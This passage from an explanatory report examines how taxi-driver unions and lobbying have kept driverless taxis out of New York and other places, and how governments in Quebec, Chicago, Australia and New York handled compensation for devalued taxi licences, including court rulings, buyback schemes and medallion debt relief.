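The city's testing permit expired on 31 March. Zipper observed in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026) that Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive the permit. Mamdani has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when setting rules for driverless cars, according to Sayers in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (2026). Others continued road testing. In September the city's transport department said that Tesla was testing a "supervised" system there, in which a driver can take control at any point, as Khalifeh reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (2026).

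In the first half of 2026, Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million on lobbying state officials, while Waymo spent $1.1 million, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. The same group spent almost $12 million more supporting Hochul's primary campaign. But most of Uber's money went towards a law to lower its insurance costs, which it largely got. Uber seems to have had the governor's attention, but the figures don't show that it bought the decision against Waymo's robotaxis, which the unions also wanted.

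Waymo has since begun building its own coalition. A Better Road Forward, a group it funds, launched in September with a former council speaker, a former head of the state's motor vehicle department and a Buffalo civil rights leader on its advisory board. Uber could call on its existing riders, but Waymo has no riders in New York, so it has recruited people with standing in Albany. Waymo also has natural allies among disabled passengers. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York complained that human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs, which a robotaxi would not do.

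### Massachusetts and Cambridge

App drivers in Massachusetts won the right to unionise in a 2024 ballot, and their App Drivers Union now represents more than 70,000 of them. In 2026 the governor's office planned to legalise driverless ride-hail through a provision in the Mass Wins Act, a bill meant to attract investment. Wilkins, citing a Boston Globe investigation, reports that the union and other labour leaders met the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, and that the governor's office dropped the provision in the spring. Paley said only that the state had listened to labour, employers and "innovation leaders".

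Under Olson's theory, 70,000 drivers with modest individual stakes should find it hard to act together. The union avoided this problem because the law had given it a recognised status and a reason to exist before robotaxis became an issue, so it did not have to organise drivers from scratch.

The dispute then moved to the city level. In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, and several groups warned the city's Transportation Committee about economic and safety risks, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

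### A safety study and its retraction

Drivers who want to keep robotaxis out have their own jobs at stake, but safety concerns everyone. Most research compares Waymo with the average motorist. In a study reported by Streetsblog USA (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Professional drivers would be a fairer comparison, since robotaxis would replace them.

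In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, worked with Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving, to make that comparison. They found that Waymo had about two-thirds fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles. But they also reported, in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of the for-hire vehicles.

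City Journal pointed out, in an article favourable to robotaxis, that the second result compared three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. The rates are 0.014 and 0.009 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the margins of error overlapped, so the data could not show that Waymo was worse.

The researchers also mistakenly used two definitions of serious injury. Their citywide count came from police records and used a broad category that included fractures and concussions, but their count for for-hire vehicles came from the TLC's records of "critical" injuries, which threaten life or are likely to disable someone for a long time. This gave about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one across the city, but 16 serious crashes to 15 fatal ones for for-hire vehicles. Taken literally, those figures mean that taxi and app drivers almost never seriously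 injured anyone without killing someone. City Journal assumed that for-hire vehicles had the citywide ratio, which gives about 190 serious crashes instead of 16 and makes Waymo's rate roughly an eighth of theirs.

After Waymo also objected, the researchers retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in city data and definitions (editor's note on Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). In the revised version, Waymo had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87 per cent fewer crashes that caused death or serious injury. The second figure is close to City Journal's rough correction.

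Both sides had reasons to want a particular answer. Schwartz used to drive a taxi and had just co-written a novel about terrorists hijacking driverless cars, while Waymo was seeking permission to operate. The researchers still deserve credit for the retraction. Schwartz also told Nessen that he had felt "completely safe" in Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, in its revised findings, calls Waymo's safety record encouraging but asks for more miles before anyone draws firm conclusions. That caution is reasonable, because federal regulators are investigating Waymo after one of its cars struck a child near a California school, and its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin.

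Traffic is still an argument in the dispute over driverless taxis. Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's app cars, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans. Replacing New York's app cars with Waymo's would therefore mean 14.8 per cent more driving for the same trips, and possibly more, since Waymo's cars would find fewer places to park between rides. City Journal replied that denser demand in Manhattan would cut the empty miles, and that replacing yellow cabs, which drive 1.43 miles empty per passenger mile, would reduce traffic. New York had still not approved any driverless service by late September, as one would expect if the dispute were mainly about jobs rather than crash rates.

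### The taxi union, Uber and Marblegate

In October 2026, the Taxi Workers Alliance, Uber and Marblegate wrote jointly to the mayor and governor. Marblegate is an investment firm that bought up medallion loans and now owns more than 2,000 medallions. In 2021, Alliance members had gone on hunger strike to win relief from debts like those Marblegate held. The letter followed the deaths of four yellow-cab drivers at work over the summer. Nessen and Khalifeh reported that several of the drivers had been ill and had to choose between treatment and the long hours they needed to pay their bills.

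The three asked the state to put the 50-cent surcharge on yellow-cab rides into a health fund for drivers. The surcharge brings in about $24 million a year, and the money has gone to public transport since 2009. They also wanted more money for the existing funds that serve app and livery drivers. Desai called the companies' support "a real breakthrough".

Uber and Marblegate gave up little by supporting the fund, because public transport would lose the money. Marblegate also needs drivers fit enough to lease its medallions. These incentives help explain how such opponents could agree on the fund, though they don't make it a bad idea. The companies' interests differ from the union's on most other issues, including lease fees and the pay floor, and the letter committed the companies to nothing on those. Their agreement on the fund is therefore weak evidence that they would stay together over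 a measure that cost one of them money.

### Where robotaxis run despite opposition

By June 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). By Waymo's own count, its cars had covered 92 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and almost 9 million in Atlanta. In September Tesla launched its Cybercab, a taxi designed without a steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida.

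Drivers have protested in some of these places too. In July they rallied against Waymo's expansion around Atlanta and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). But Georgia and Texas had legalised driverless cars in 2017, before there were any robotaxis for drivers to organise against. To stop the service, drivers there would have to persuade the state to withdraw something people already use. Uber had a similar advantage in New York in 2015, because it was already running when the council took up the cap. New York law now favours the opponents of driverless taxis, because it requires a person at the wheel and they only need it to stay unchanged.

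California doesn't fit a simple contrast between states with strong and weak unions. Labour has considerable influence there, yet in 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission let robotaxi companies charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. As with Uber ten years earlier, the state rather than the city had the power to decide.

The outcome is still undecided in Illinois and Minneapolis. An Illinois bill for a pilot program for autonomous vehicles has stalled while Waymo maps Chicago and app drivers warn of job losses (Shepherd, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, 2026). Minneapolis has considered making robotaxi companies pay licensed drivers to monitor their cars (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026).

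Washington's council is considering a bargain that would admit robotaxis and give app drivers the right to organise, under a revised bill from November that Rogers explains in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (2026). Companies would pay 7.5 cents a mile. For the first three years, a quarter of the revenue from this charge and from permit fees, after the city's costs, would go towards retraining displaced drivers. If 800 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the mileage charge would raise $3 million, of which at most $750,000 a year would go to retraining. The bill also limits each operator to 200 cars and the whole city to 800. If four companies reached their limit, a fifth could not enter until the council passed a new law.

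## Whether the state owes compensation for a lost licence value

Governments can have reasons to compensate licence owners even when the law doesn't require it. Quebec has paid its former taxi permit owners more than C$873 million. In March 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that Quebec had never expropriated them, so in the court's view of the law it owed them nothing more.

### Three grounds for payment

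If the state takes private property, the owner has a legal right to payment. Americans call this a taking, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for it. Canadians call it expropriation. Owners can also have a moral claim without a legal one. For taxis, that claim usually rests on reliance, because people committed their savings under a rule that the state later changed. A government may also pay owners so that they don't block a reform.

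| Ground | What owners must have | What the payment should equal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Property that the state took | Its market value when taken |
| Reliance | A loss from acting on the state's assurances | What relying cost them, such as the purchase price |
| Political price | Power to stop or delay the reform | Whatever gets the reform passed |

The Australian state of Victoria faced all three at once in 2017, when its government proposed to legalise ride-hail and revoke permanent taxi licences. One parliamentary committee asked whether revocation was compatible with the state's human rights charter, but took no further action after the minister replied. The chair of another committee made the reliance argument in his foreword to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Commercial Passenger Vehicle Industry Bill 2017* (2017). He objected that people had bought licences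 from the government as a capital asset, at a high price, and that the government now proposed to cut their value to zero. His committee had already urged the upper house to put off debating the bill until the government settled a satisfactory compensation package, and the government had to take that threat of delay seriously whatever it thought of the moral argument.

### The reliance argument

The argument for owners has five steps:

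1. The state created the asset by limiting the number of licences and letting holders sell them.
2. It sold the asset or taxed it, as it would any other property.
3. It encouraged people to buy.
4. It then destroyed the asset's value.
5. Someone who leads others to rely on an arrangement and then changes it should make good their loss.

Quebec fits the first three steps fairly well, according to Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Demande d'autorisation d'appel* (2026), the permit owners' application to the Supreme Court of Canada. The province fixed the number of permits in each area, and its transport commission supervised sales and reported market prices. Owners paid capital gains tax when they sold, and courts counted permits among a couple's assets in a divorce. A 2001 law confirmed that owners could sell, bequeath or borrow against older permits, partly to give lenders such as the financial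 cooperative Desjardins better security. The application is one side's brief, but most of these facts come from the trial judgment.

The first step may apply too broadly. The legal scholar Buchanan, in *Pulling the Rug Out From Under People Is Unfair*, observes that every law creates and destroys economic value. The price of a house depends on zoning and mortgage tax relief, so if creating value were enough to make the state liable, almost any reform would require compensation. A permit depends on the law more completely than a house does, since nothing is left of it after repeal. But the permit's price came from keeping other drivers out, at passengers' expense, so compensating the owner can look like rewarding past privilege.

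Buchanan's example of rent control helps to show which owners this objection applies to. A rent-controlled building sells for a low price because its rents are low. If the city then repeals the control, the buyer gets a windfall, while the landlord who suffered the original loss may have sold long ago. With taxi permits, a late buyer loses instead, because the transitional gains trap meant they paid the full value of the privilege and never enjoyed a windfall. The objection has more force against someone who got a permit cheaply and collected rent from it for decades.

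Contract law offers two ways to measure such a loss. Reliance damages put people back where they would have been had they never relied on the promise, and expectation damages put them where they would be if the other party had kept it. Quebec's first payment, C$250 million in 2018, was close to the expectation measure because it partly covered the fall in permits' market value. After abolishing the permits, Quebec switched to a measure close to reliance, basing compensation on what each owner had originally paid, without adjusting for inflation.

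Suppose one owner paid C$20,000 in 1980 and another paid C$160,000 in 2013. Refunding the purchase price gives the second owner eight times as much for an identical permit. The owners' lawyers call this plainly unjust and say that even the government's own expert agreed it was unfair. Reliance can justify part of the difference, because the early buyer put less money at risk, but it can't justify ignoring inflation. A refund of the purchase price also overlooks owners who relied on their permits for retirement. An owner who expected to retire on the proceeds of a sale may have saved little else since 1980, and that decision cost far more than C$20,000.

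The taxes in the second step add less to the argument than they seem to. Governments also tax gains on shares, but they don't compensate shareholders when a company fails. Investors accept that risk in the hope of a gain. This reply is weaker when the government itself sold the licence. New York sold independent medallions for up to $965,000 at its last auctions, and a private seller who charged that much and then made the goods worthless could expect to be sued.

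Encouragement raises a different difficulty, because a reliable promise of compensation is itself an encouragement to buy. In the formula for a medallion's price, *h* stands for the yearly chance that the privilege ends, and raising it from zero to 10 per cent cut the invented medallion's price from $1,000,000 to about $333,000. If the state promises to refund a share *c* of the market price, a buyer risks only the remainder:

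*P* = *R* / (*r* + (1 − *c*)*h* − *g*)

With full compensation (*c* = 1), the risk drops out, and buyers again pay $1,000,000 for an asset with a one-in-ten chance of ending each year. The promise therefore triples the amount the state will eventually have to pay. Even a promise to refund half would raise the price to $500,000. The objection is weaker in a first case, because a payment that nobody expected could not have led anyone to buy. But after each payment, the next group of investors will expect compensation too.

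The Court of Appeal described Quebec's permit market as speculative. The owners reply that there was no evidence of this and that prices were fairly stable from 2006 to 2014.

The fourth step, that the state destroyed the value, is the most doubtful in cities that kept their permits. New York medallions lost most of their market value while the law still gave their owners the sole right to street hails in most of Manhattan. Travel agents and booksellers also lost income to online competitors, and nobody compensated them. If competition from the apps caused the loss, taxi owners need a further reason to be compensated when booksellers were not. The best reason is that the state had promised to keep competitors out. The main issue in Chicago was whether a taxi licence contained such a promise.

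### Chicago: a right to operate, but not to exclude

Chicago's taxi owners sued after the city let ride-hail companies operate under lighter rules, arguing that the city had taken their property without compensation. In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim. Judge Richard Posner accepted that a medallion was property, but held that it gave its owner the right to run a taxi, not to keep out other kinds of transport. He compared a medallion to a coffee shop's licence, which doesn't let the owner stop a tea shop from opening. He thought the taxi owners would have had a better case if the city had confiscated their medallions, since they could not lawfully run taxis without them.

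Posner's distinction is sound as law, but it protects only the owner's permission to work, which had almost no market value by itself. Buyers had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a medallion because it also came with a limit on how many other people could do the same work.

Chicago had never promised that no new kind of service would appear. If a city had explicitly promised exclusivity, a court might have enforced the promise as a contract.

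### Quebec: from C$144 million to nothing

Quebec went further than Chicago and abolished the permits. Uber began operating there in October 2014, outside the taxi law. Just before it arrived, the average permit was worth C$160,861, and all permits together were worth about C$1.2 billion. In September 2016 the province legalised Uber's service through a "pilot project", which it renewed each year. The taxi industry asked a court to declare the province's deal with Uber illegal, but a judge ruled that the transport minister had acted within his authority, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber wins Quebec Superior Court battle* (2017).

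Dama Metellus, a taxi owner and driver, filed for a class action against Quebec on 20 September 2016. He alleged that the province had in effect expropriated permit owners through gross negligence and a refusal to respect its own laws, according to *Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec*, a summary by his lawyers, Trudel Johnston & Lespérance. In October 2019, while the case was under way, the legislature passed a law that ended permit sales immediately and abolished the permits a year later.

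The government had already partly conceded the moral claim in September 2017, when the responsible minister acknowledged its responsibility to compensate owners for their permits' lost value. The night before the 2019 law passed, a minister proposed an amendment that would have barred claims for anything beyond the official programmes, then withdrew it. Canadian legislatures can exclude compensation if they do so clearly, which the owners accept. The legal right to compensation is therefore only a default, and a government willing to accept the political consequences can remove it.

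In June 2024 Justice Silvana Conte of Quebec's Superior Court ruled that the province had taken the owners' property without paying enough for it, according to Global News' *Judge orders Quebec to pay over $144M to taxi permit holders*. The owners had asked for C$308.9 million, the permits' market value in 2014 minus what the province had already paid. Conte valued the permits as of September 2016, treating the pilot project as the start of the expropriation. She deducted the earlier payments and the value of equipment, which left C$143.9 million before interest. The owners' lawyers put the award at more than C$219 million, which presumably includes interest. Conte refused to award punitive damages.

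Conte's figures imply that the permits were still worth roughly C$1 billion when the province legalised Uber, after two years of illegal competition. Most of their value therefore disappeared after the government acted. This makes the fourth step of the reliance argument, about who destroyed the value, stronger in Quebec than in New York.

The Court of Appeal overturned the award on 25 March 2026. Quebec's Civil Code allows the state to force an owner to give up property only for a public purpose and in return for just compensation paid beforehand. Courts also recognise "disguised" expropriation, in which a law leaves people as owners on paper but removes every reasonable use of what they own. Most such cases concern land that a city has zoned too strictly. The law firm Langlois explains the court's three reasons in *Taxi-owner permits* (2026):

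- The state regulated permits so heavily that they lacked the usual attributes of property. They were closer to a privilege that the state had granted.
- Even if they were property, the owners could still run taxis. They had lost a monopoly and the value that came with it.
- The government gained nothing from abolishing the permits, and expropriation requires some benefit to the state or the public.

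The court wrote that a state that ends a monopoly without appropriating its essence or its fruits "does not expropriate. It governs." The court also worried that accepting the owners' position would make governments afraid to modernise old regulations.

The second reason brings Quebec close to Chicago, even though Quebec had abolished its permits. Posner took the possibility of confiscation seriously because confiscating a medallion would stop its owner from working. Quebec abolished the permit requirement as well as the permits, so every former owner could carry on driving. But this reasoning fits some owners much better than others. According to evidence at the trial, 27 per cent of owners leased out their permits and did not drive. They had used their permits only to collect rent, and after 2020 nobody needed to rent one. They could still run a taxi, but the law now allowed everybody to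 do so.

The third reason is harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal government had to compensate Manitoba Fisheries, a company the government had put out of business by giving a state corporation the sole right to export fish. The state had acquired the company's customers. Quebec ended a monopoly without taking it over, and the Court of Appeal considered that difference decisive. The owners' lawyers answer that abolishing an intangible asset such as a permit leaves nothing for the state to acquire, so under the court's test it could never count as disguised expropriation. They fear for the status of fishing quotas and patents, which also exist only by law.

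They also say that the state did benefit, because charges on ride-hail trips brought it hundreds of millions of dollars. This argument is weaker, since a tax on a new service is not obviously something the state took from the old one. Their strongest legal point relies on a precedent, *Annapolis* (2022), a Nova Scotia case in which the Supreme Court remarked that Quebec law does not require the state to acquire anything. The Court of Appeal nonetheless held that acquisition is essential, and that courts presume it in cases about land.

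On 25 May 2026, Metellus applied to the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, and in September his lawyers still listed the application as pending. Even if he loses, the owners keep the C$873 million they received through the legislature and the government's own programmes. That averages roughly C$116,000 for each of about 7,500 permits, or 72 per cent of the average price before Uber arrived, and the legal dispute was only about the rest.

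### Platforms and cities that broke or ignored the rules

A claim against the platform depends on the platform having broken the law, not on whether a licence is property. In January 2017 a Quebec judge authorised a C$300 million class action against Uber covering 15,000 taxi drivers, about C$20,000 each. "They are taking the revenue of people who comply with the law," the drivers' lawyer said in CTV News' *Taxi drivers get green light to sue Uber for $300 million* (2017). The case still had no trial date seven years later, according to CTV News' *Uber legacy* (2024).

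This theory covers people whom the permit case left out. A lease driver had no permit to lose but could have lost fares, and an owner-driver could have lost both. The theory also covers October 2014 to September 2016, a period Conte excluded from what the province owed. A taxi driver would find it hard to argue that Uber earned its fares illegally after the province legalised the service. The amount lost is also difficult to prove, since many app passengers, as in New York, would not otherwise have taken a taxi.

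Australian drivers and owners had more success. In March 2024, just before the trial was due to begin, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria. More than 8,000 taxi and hire-car owners and drivers had joined, alleging that Uber had launched in four states knowing that its service was illegal there. The settlement averages at most A$34,000 per person before deducting legal costs and the share owed to the firm that funded the case. Because Uber settled, the court did not decide whether taxi drivers can recover fares lost to an illegal competitor.

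In *Metro Taxi Ltd. v. City of Ottawa* (2024), an Ontario judge agreed with taxi owners that the city had been negligent in enforcing its taxi by-law against Uber between 2014 and 2016. This argument is attractive because it leaves the city free to change its rules. Ottawa could have legalised Uber on the first day, and would then have had a good defence. It was at fault because it kept a by-law that taxi owners had to pay to obey, while doing too little about a company that ignored it.

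Cities will object that they cannot enforce every by-law and must decide where to send their inspectors. If any business harmed by a rival's violation could sue, restaurants would have claims over unlicensed food stalls. A narrower duty might survive that objection if it applied only where the city itself sells or restricts the licences and knows that one competitor is breaking the rules on a large scale. The Ottawa judgment was a trial ruling on liability that did not set damages, and the Quebec owners' experience shows that a win at trial may be worth little.

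### A lawyer with debts and a programmer without a licence

If a state let an AI service give legal advice that only lawyers could give before, a lawyer who had borrowed $200,000 to qualify would have almost no legal claim to compensation. Posner's reasoning applies directly, because the lawyer may still practise and never had a right to exclude other kinds of service. Even the reasoning most favourable to taxi owners would not help the lawyer. In 2007 Quebec's Court of Appeal called a taxi permit more than a mere privilege like a driving licence, because it had substantial value of its own. An occupational licence resembles the driving licence because it is personal and nobody can buy it.

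The lawyer's reliance claim is stronger. The state required the training, made it a crime in many places to do the work without a licence, and often lent students the money. But it never capped the number of lawyers as New York capped taxis, and much of the debt paid for skills that remain useful. The size of the claim would also depend on the lawyer's age. Ignoring interest, if the licence adds $40,000 a year to the lawyer's earnings, the extra income matches the original debt after five years. A new graduate could therefore lose nearly the whole investment, while a partner near retirement recovered it long ago.

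A programmer who loses work to AI has no licence for the state to devalue and may have no debt. Schools and ministers may have urged young people to learn to code, but they never promised to keep competitors out. Like the bookseller, the programmer therefore gets little help from arguments based on a taking or on reliance. Programmers also cannot hold up a reform, because AI companies need no change in the law to sell software that writes software. Yet the programmer's fall in income could be larger than the lawyer's. A case for paying the programmer would have to start from need, which is also why governments help people who lose their jobs for any other reason.

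## What the compensation schemes paid and who funded them

Taxi owners have won few court awards that they could keep, so most of their compensation came from schemes that governments set up. Each scheme's designers must decide who qualifies, what loss to measure, how much to pay, who will fund it and when to pay.

How much of an owner's loss a payment appears to cover can depend heavily on the date used to value the licence. A Melbourne taxi licence sold for about A$500,000 in 2010–11 and about A$175,000 in April 2016. A payment of A$100,000 is 20 per cent of the earlier price but 57 per cent of the later one.

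### Buybacks, hardship funds and debt relief

In a buyback, the government pays owners to give up their licences. A hardship fund pays people according to need, so applicants must show that they cannot meet their debts or living costs. Debt relief reduces what an owner owes and lets them keep the licence, and any public money goes to the lender. Several Australian states also made "transition payments", fixed sums for each licence that did not depend on need.

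Suppose two New York owners hold identical medallions, and one still owes $500,000 on a medallion loan while the other has paid off a loan over 30 years of driving. A buyback at a set price would pay both the same amount. Debt relief would give the second owner nothing, although both medallions lost the same value. A hardship fund might help either owner, depending on savings and income.

The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Commercial Passenger Vehicle Industry Act 2017 reforms* (2019) compares the Australian schemes but cautions that the states' taxi industries differ greatly in size. The table lists three of them alongside New York's programme and Canberra's decision to pay nothing.

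| Place | Who qualified | Loss measured | Main payment | Funded by | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Taxi plate owners | None; a flat sum per plate | A$20,000 a plate, for up to two; later an offer of A$150,000 per Sydney plate, for up to six | Levy of A$1 a trip, rising to A$1.20 | First offer 2015, last offer November 2022 |
| Victoria | Taxi and hire-car licence owners | None for the main payment; need for the hardship fund | A$100,000 for a first city taxi licence, A$50,000 for each of the next three | Levy of A$1 a trip | October 2017 to mid-2018 |
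| Western Australia | Perth plate owners | Purchase price less income from the plate | A$100,000 to A$250,255 for a full city plate | Levy of 10 per cent of the fare, up to A$10 | Buyback complete by 2019 |
| New York | Owners of up to six medallions whose lenders agreed | Debt above $200,000 | Debt cut to $200,000, including a $30,000 grant | Lenders and the city | Mostly September 2022 to January 2023 |
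| Canberra | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nobody | Never |

### New South Wales raises its offer

New South Wales legalised ride-hail in late 2015 and offered owners A$20,000 per taxi plate, for up to two plates. Plates had sold for A$367,000 in 2014, according to Startup Daily's *The NSW government is giving the taxi industry nearly $1 billion* (2022), so the payment per plate was about 5 per cent of the 2014 price.

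The state had some justification for paying so little. Owners kept their plates and the exclusive right to pick up passengers at ranks and on the street, and the government stopped issuing new Sydney plates for four years. A state taskforce had concluded that owners "should have been aware of the significant policy risks", though it thought the government had added to confusion about what a plate was. The state was more generous where it abolished a licence altogether. It refunded 99 hire-car owners what they had paid, adjusted for inflation, an average of A$82,868.

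Keeping the plates did little to protect their value. The average price of a Sydney plate fell from A$71,250 in July 2019 to about A$30,000 by late 2022. In 2018 the state opened a A$142 million hardship scheme for owners who had large plate debts or needed the income from their plates to cover basic living costs, and 1,258 people applied.

In September 2022 the New South Wales government offered A$100,000 for each Sydney plate in a A$645 million package. Owners were dissatisfied, and in November the government raised the offer to A$150,000 and the package to A$905 million, as The New Daily's *Higher taxi plate levy proposed in New South Wales* reported. The offer for regional plates ranged from A$40,000 to A$195,000. The transport minister, David Elliott, called this the final offer and said he would not introduce the legislation if the industry refused it.

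The new Sydney figure was five times the market price of a plate and 41 per cent of the 2014 price. Owners' losses had not grown by A$50,000 a plate between September and November, so the increase appears to have been offered to win their agreement. Elliott gave a different reason, saying that families should not carry debts "through no fault of their own".

A flat payment also treats owners differently depending on when they bought. With a payment of A$150,000, someone who paid A$400,000 for a plate in 2012 would still be A$250,000 short, while someone who paid A$70,000 in 2019 would make a profit, unless the rules excluded recent buyers.

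#### How long the levy has to last

Passengers were to fund the package through a levy on every taxi and ride-hail trip. It began in 2018 at A$1, for a maximum of five years. The 2022 package raised it to A$1.20, or A$1.32 with sales tax, and extended it to 2030. Before the pandemic, people in the state took around 175 million such trips a year:

A$1.20 × 175 million = A$210 million a year

A$905 million / A$210 million = 4.3 years

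When trips fall, the levy has to run longer, because the sum owed to plate owners stays the same. If trips had fallen by 40 per cent in the pandemic and stayed at that level, the levy would have raised A$126 million a year and taken 7.2 years to cover the package. The government's timetable left room for such a drop. Seven years at the earlier number of trips would raise almost A$1.5 billion, and the levy had already raised more than A$250 million by November 2022. Some of the margin may cover interest and administration costs.

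### Victoria pays quickly, but taxes its hardship payments

Victoria revoked every taxi and hire-car licence and let anyone who met its standards register a vehicle. Its first plan, in 2016, was to compensate owners for at most two licences and to charge passengers a levy of A$2 a trip. The Conversation called the plan the most generous in Australia but still far from fair. The state later doubled the limit to four licences and halved the levy.

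The scheme paid A$329.5 million to 4,139 licence holders, an average of about A$79,600. The cap applied to each legal owner, so a company, a family trust and a pension fund each counted separately. A trade association pointed out that someone with four city licences in one name received A$250,000, while someone who had put each licence in a separate entity received A$400,000. The parliamentary committee noted that 98 per cent of holders had four licences or fewer. That is a fair reply to fleet owners who disliked the cap, but it does not address the A$150,000 difference between two people with four licences each.

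The state also set up a hardship scheme, the Fairness Fund, which paid A$56.75 million to 693 people, an average of about A$81,900 each. Officials had planned for at least 150 applications but received 1,247. The state's ombudsman found that the department had given the fund too few staff and had not explained the delays to applicants. The department replied that it had taken extra time so that people could supply missing evidence.

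The tax treatment of the Fairness Fund was a more expensive mistake. The Australian Tax Office treated the transition payments as compensation for a lost asset but counted Fairness Fund payments as income, and tax typically took 25 to 45 per cent of them. Many recipients had already used the money to pay down their loans. Denis Nelthorpe, who ran a legal service that helped applicants, described people in their sixties who had cleared their debts and then owed A$80,000 to A$100,000 in tax, which they could not hope to earn by driving a taxi. The committee concluded that the state could have avoided this by structuring the payments as capital. Recipients could then have kept more, or the state could have spent less for the same benefit.

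Victoria's levy has no end date. Passengers took just over 60 million trips in 2018–19, so at A$1 a trip it would take a little over six years to recover the A$386 million cost of the two schemes.

### Western Australia subtracts what the plate has earned

Western Australia tried to pay each owner according to that owner's loss. Western Australia's Department of Transport's *Proposal for Industry Funded Voluntary Buy-Back Scheme of Perth Owned Taxi Plates* (2017) defined the loss as follows:

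net loss = price paid − lease income since purchase − earlier assistance

The lease income, which the department called a "monopoly profit", is the plate's scarcity rent. The department used average lease rates, so owners who drove their own taxis faced the same deduction as those who leased out their plates.

A hypothetical owner who bought a plate for A$300,000 in 2013 would have earned A$62,400 from four years of leasing it at A$300 a week and received a A$20,000 transition grant from the state, leaving a net loss of A$217,600. Another who paid A$150,000 in 1997 would have earned A$312,000 in lease income. Under this formula, the second owner would have lost nothing and would receive only the scheme's minimum payment for a first plate. The department proposed a minimum of A$145,000, in line with what the industry expected. The final law set it at A$100,000 and based payments on similar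 facts: how long the owner had held the plate, what it had cost and what it had earned.

The formula deals better than a flat sum with the complaint that compensation rewards past privilege, but it leaves out the cost of the money tied up in the plate. At 5 per cent interest, the first owner would have paid or forgone A$60,000 over the four years, almost as much as the lease income the formula deducts. The state would therefore have treated a late buyer's ordinary return as a windfall.

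The state also let anyone who had sold a plate between January 2016 and early November 2017 claim what the buyback would have paid, minus the sale price. The buyback cost A$118.9 million. Transition grants, other assistance and a small hardship fund, which paid A$67,287 on average, brought the total to A$147.8 million.

The department preferred a percentage levy to a flat one because passengers on short trips are the most likely to give up a ride if the price rises. It estimated that a levy of A$2 per trip would reduce the number of trips by 1.86 million a year, compared with 1.4 million for an 8 per cent levy. The final levy was 10 per cent and applied to trips in and around Perth.

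### Why Canberra refused

Canberra's government last sold permanent taxi licences in 1995 and decided in 2017 to pay no compensation. It reasoned that everyone who had bought from the government had earned the money back, and a report it commissioned found that people who bought privately at the average price in 2005 or earlier had also come out ahead. That is a good argument against a flat payment to every owner, but not against compensating people who bought around 2010, when the price peaked at about A$294,000. More than half of the licences had changed hands since 1995, and the government could have limited payments to recent buyers, as Western Australia's formula did in effect.

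### New York's hunger strike

New York kept its medallions and tried to reduce the loans on them. In March 2021 Mayor Bill de Blasio announced a $65 million programme that gave each qualifying owner $20,000 towards a restructured loan and up to $9,000 for monthly payments. *'I Don't See No Future'* (Schisgall, 2024) reports that the Taxi Workers Alliance said this was too little to make lenders change their terms. The maximum of $29,000 per owner was about 5 per cent of the average debt of $550,000.

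That October, members of the union went on hunger strike. Zohran Mamdani, then a state assembly member and now the city's mayor, fasted with them. They ended the strike after 15 days, on 3 November, when the city, the union and Marblegate, the largest medallion lender, reached a tentative agreement, as Mamdani recalled in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, TLC, Marblegate Asset Management, NYTWA Announce Historic Taxi Medallion Debt* (2022).

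The strike led to a new agreement that raised the grant by only $10,000, to $30,000, but also capped the debt and had the city guarantee what remained. The city's guarantee replaced the personal guarantees that owners had signed, so a driver who defaulted would no longer risk losing a home.

#### What the new loan costs

The parties took until August 2022 to settle the final terms, and interest rates rose in the meantime. Marblegate would cut each eligible loan to at most $200,000, and the city's grant would pay off $30,000 of that. The driver would be left with a loan of up to $170,000, repayable over 25 years at no more than 7.3 per cent interest.

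The monthly payment *M* on a balance *B*, with a monthly interest rate *i* and *n* equal payments, is:

*M* = *B* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*))

Here *B* is $170,000, *i* is 7.3 per cent divided by 12, or about 0.00608, and *n* is 300. The first month's interest is $1,034. Dividing that by the bracket's value, 0.838, gives a payment of $1,234, the cap the city announced. Owners had been paying $2,200 a month on average, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report*, so the payment fell by 44 per cent.

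A driver with the average debt had almost 70 per cent less left to repay. The monthly payment fell by much less because the new payments, unlike many of the old ones, pay off the debt. Nessen and Khalifeh reported that the driver still pays about $370,000 over 25 years for a medallion that now sells for around $100,000.

#### What the lenders kept

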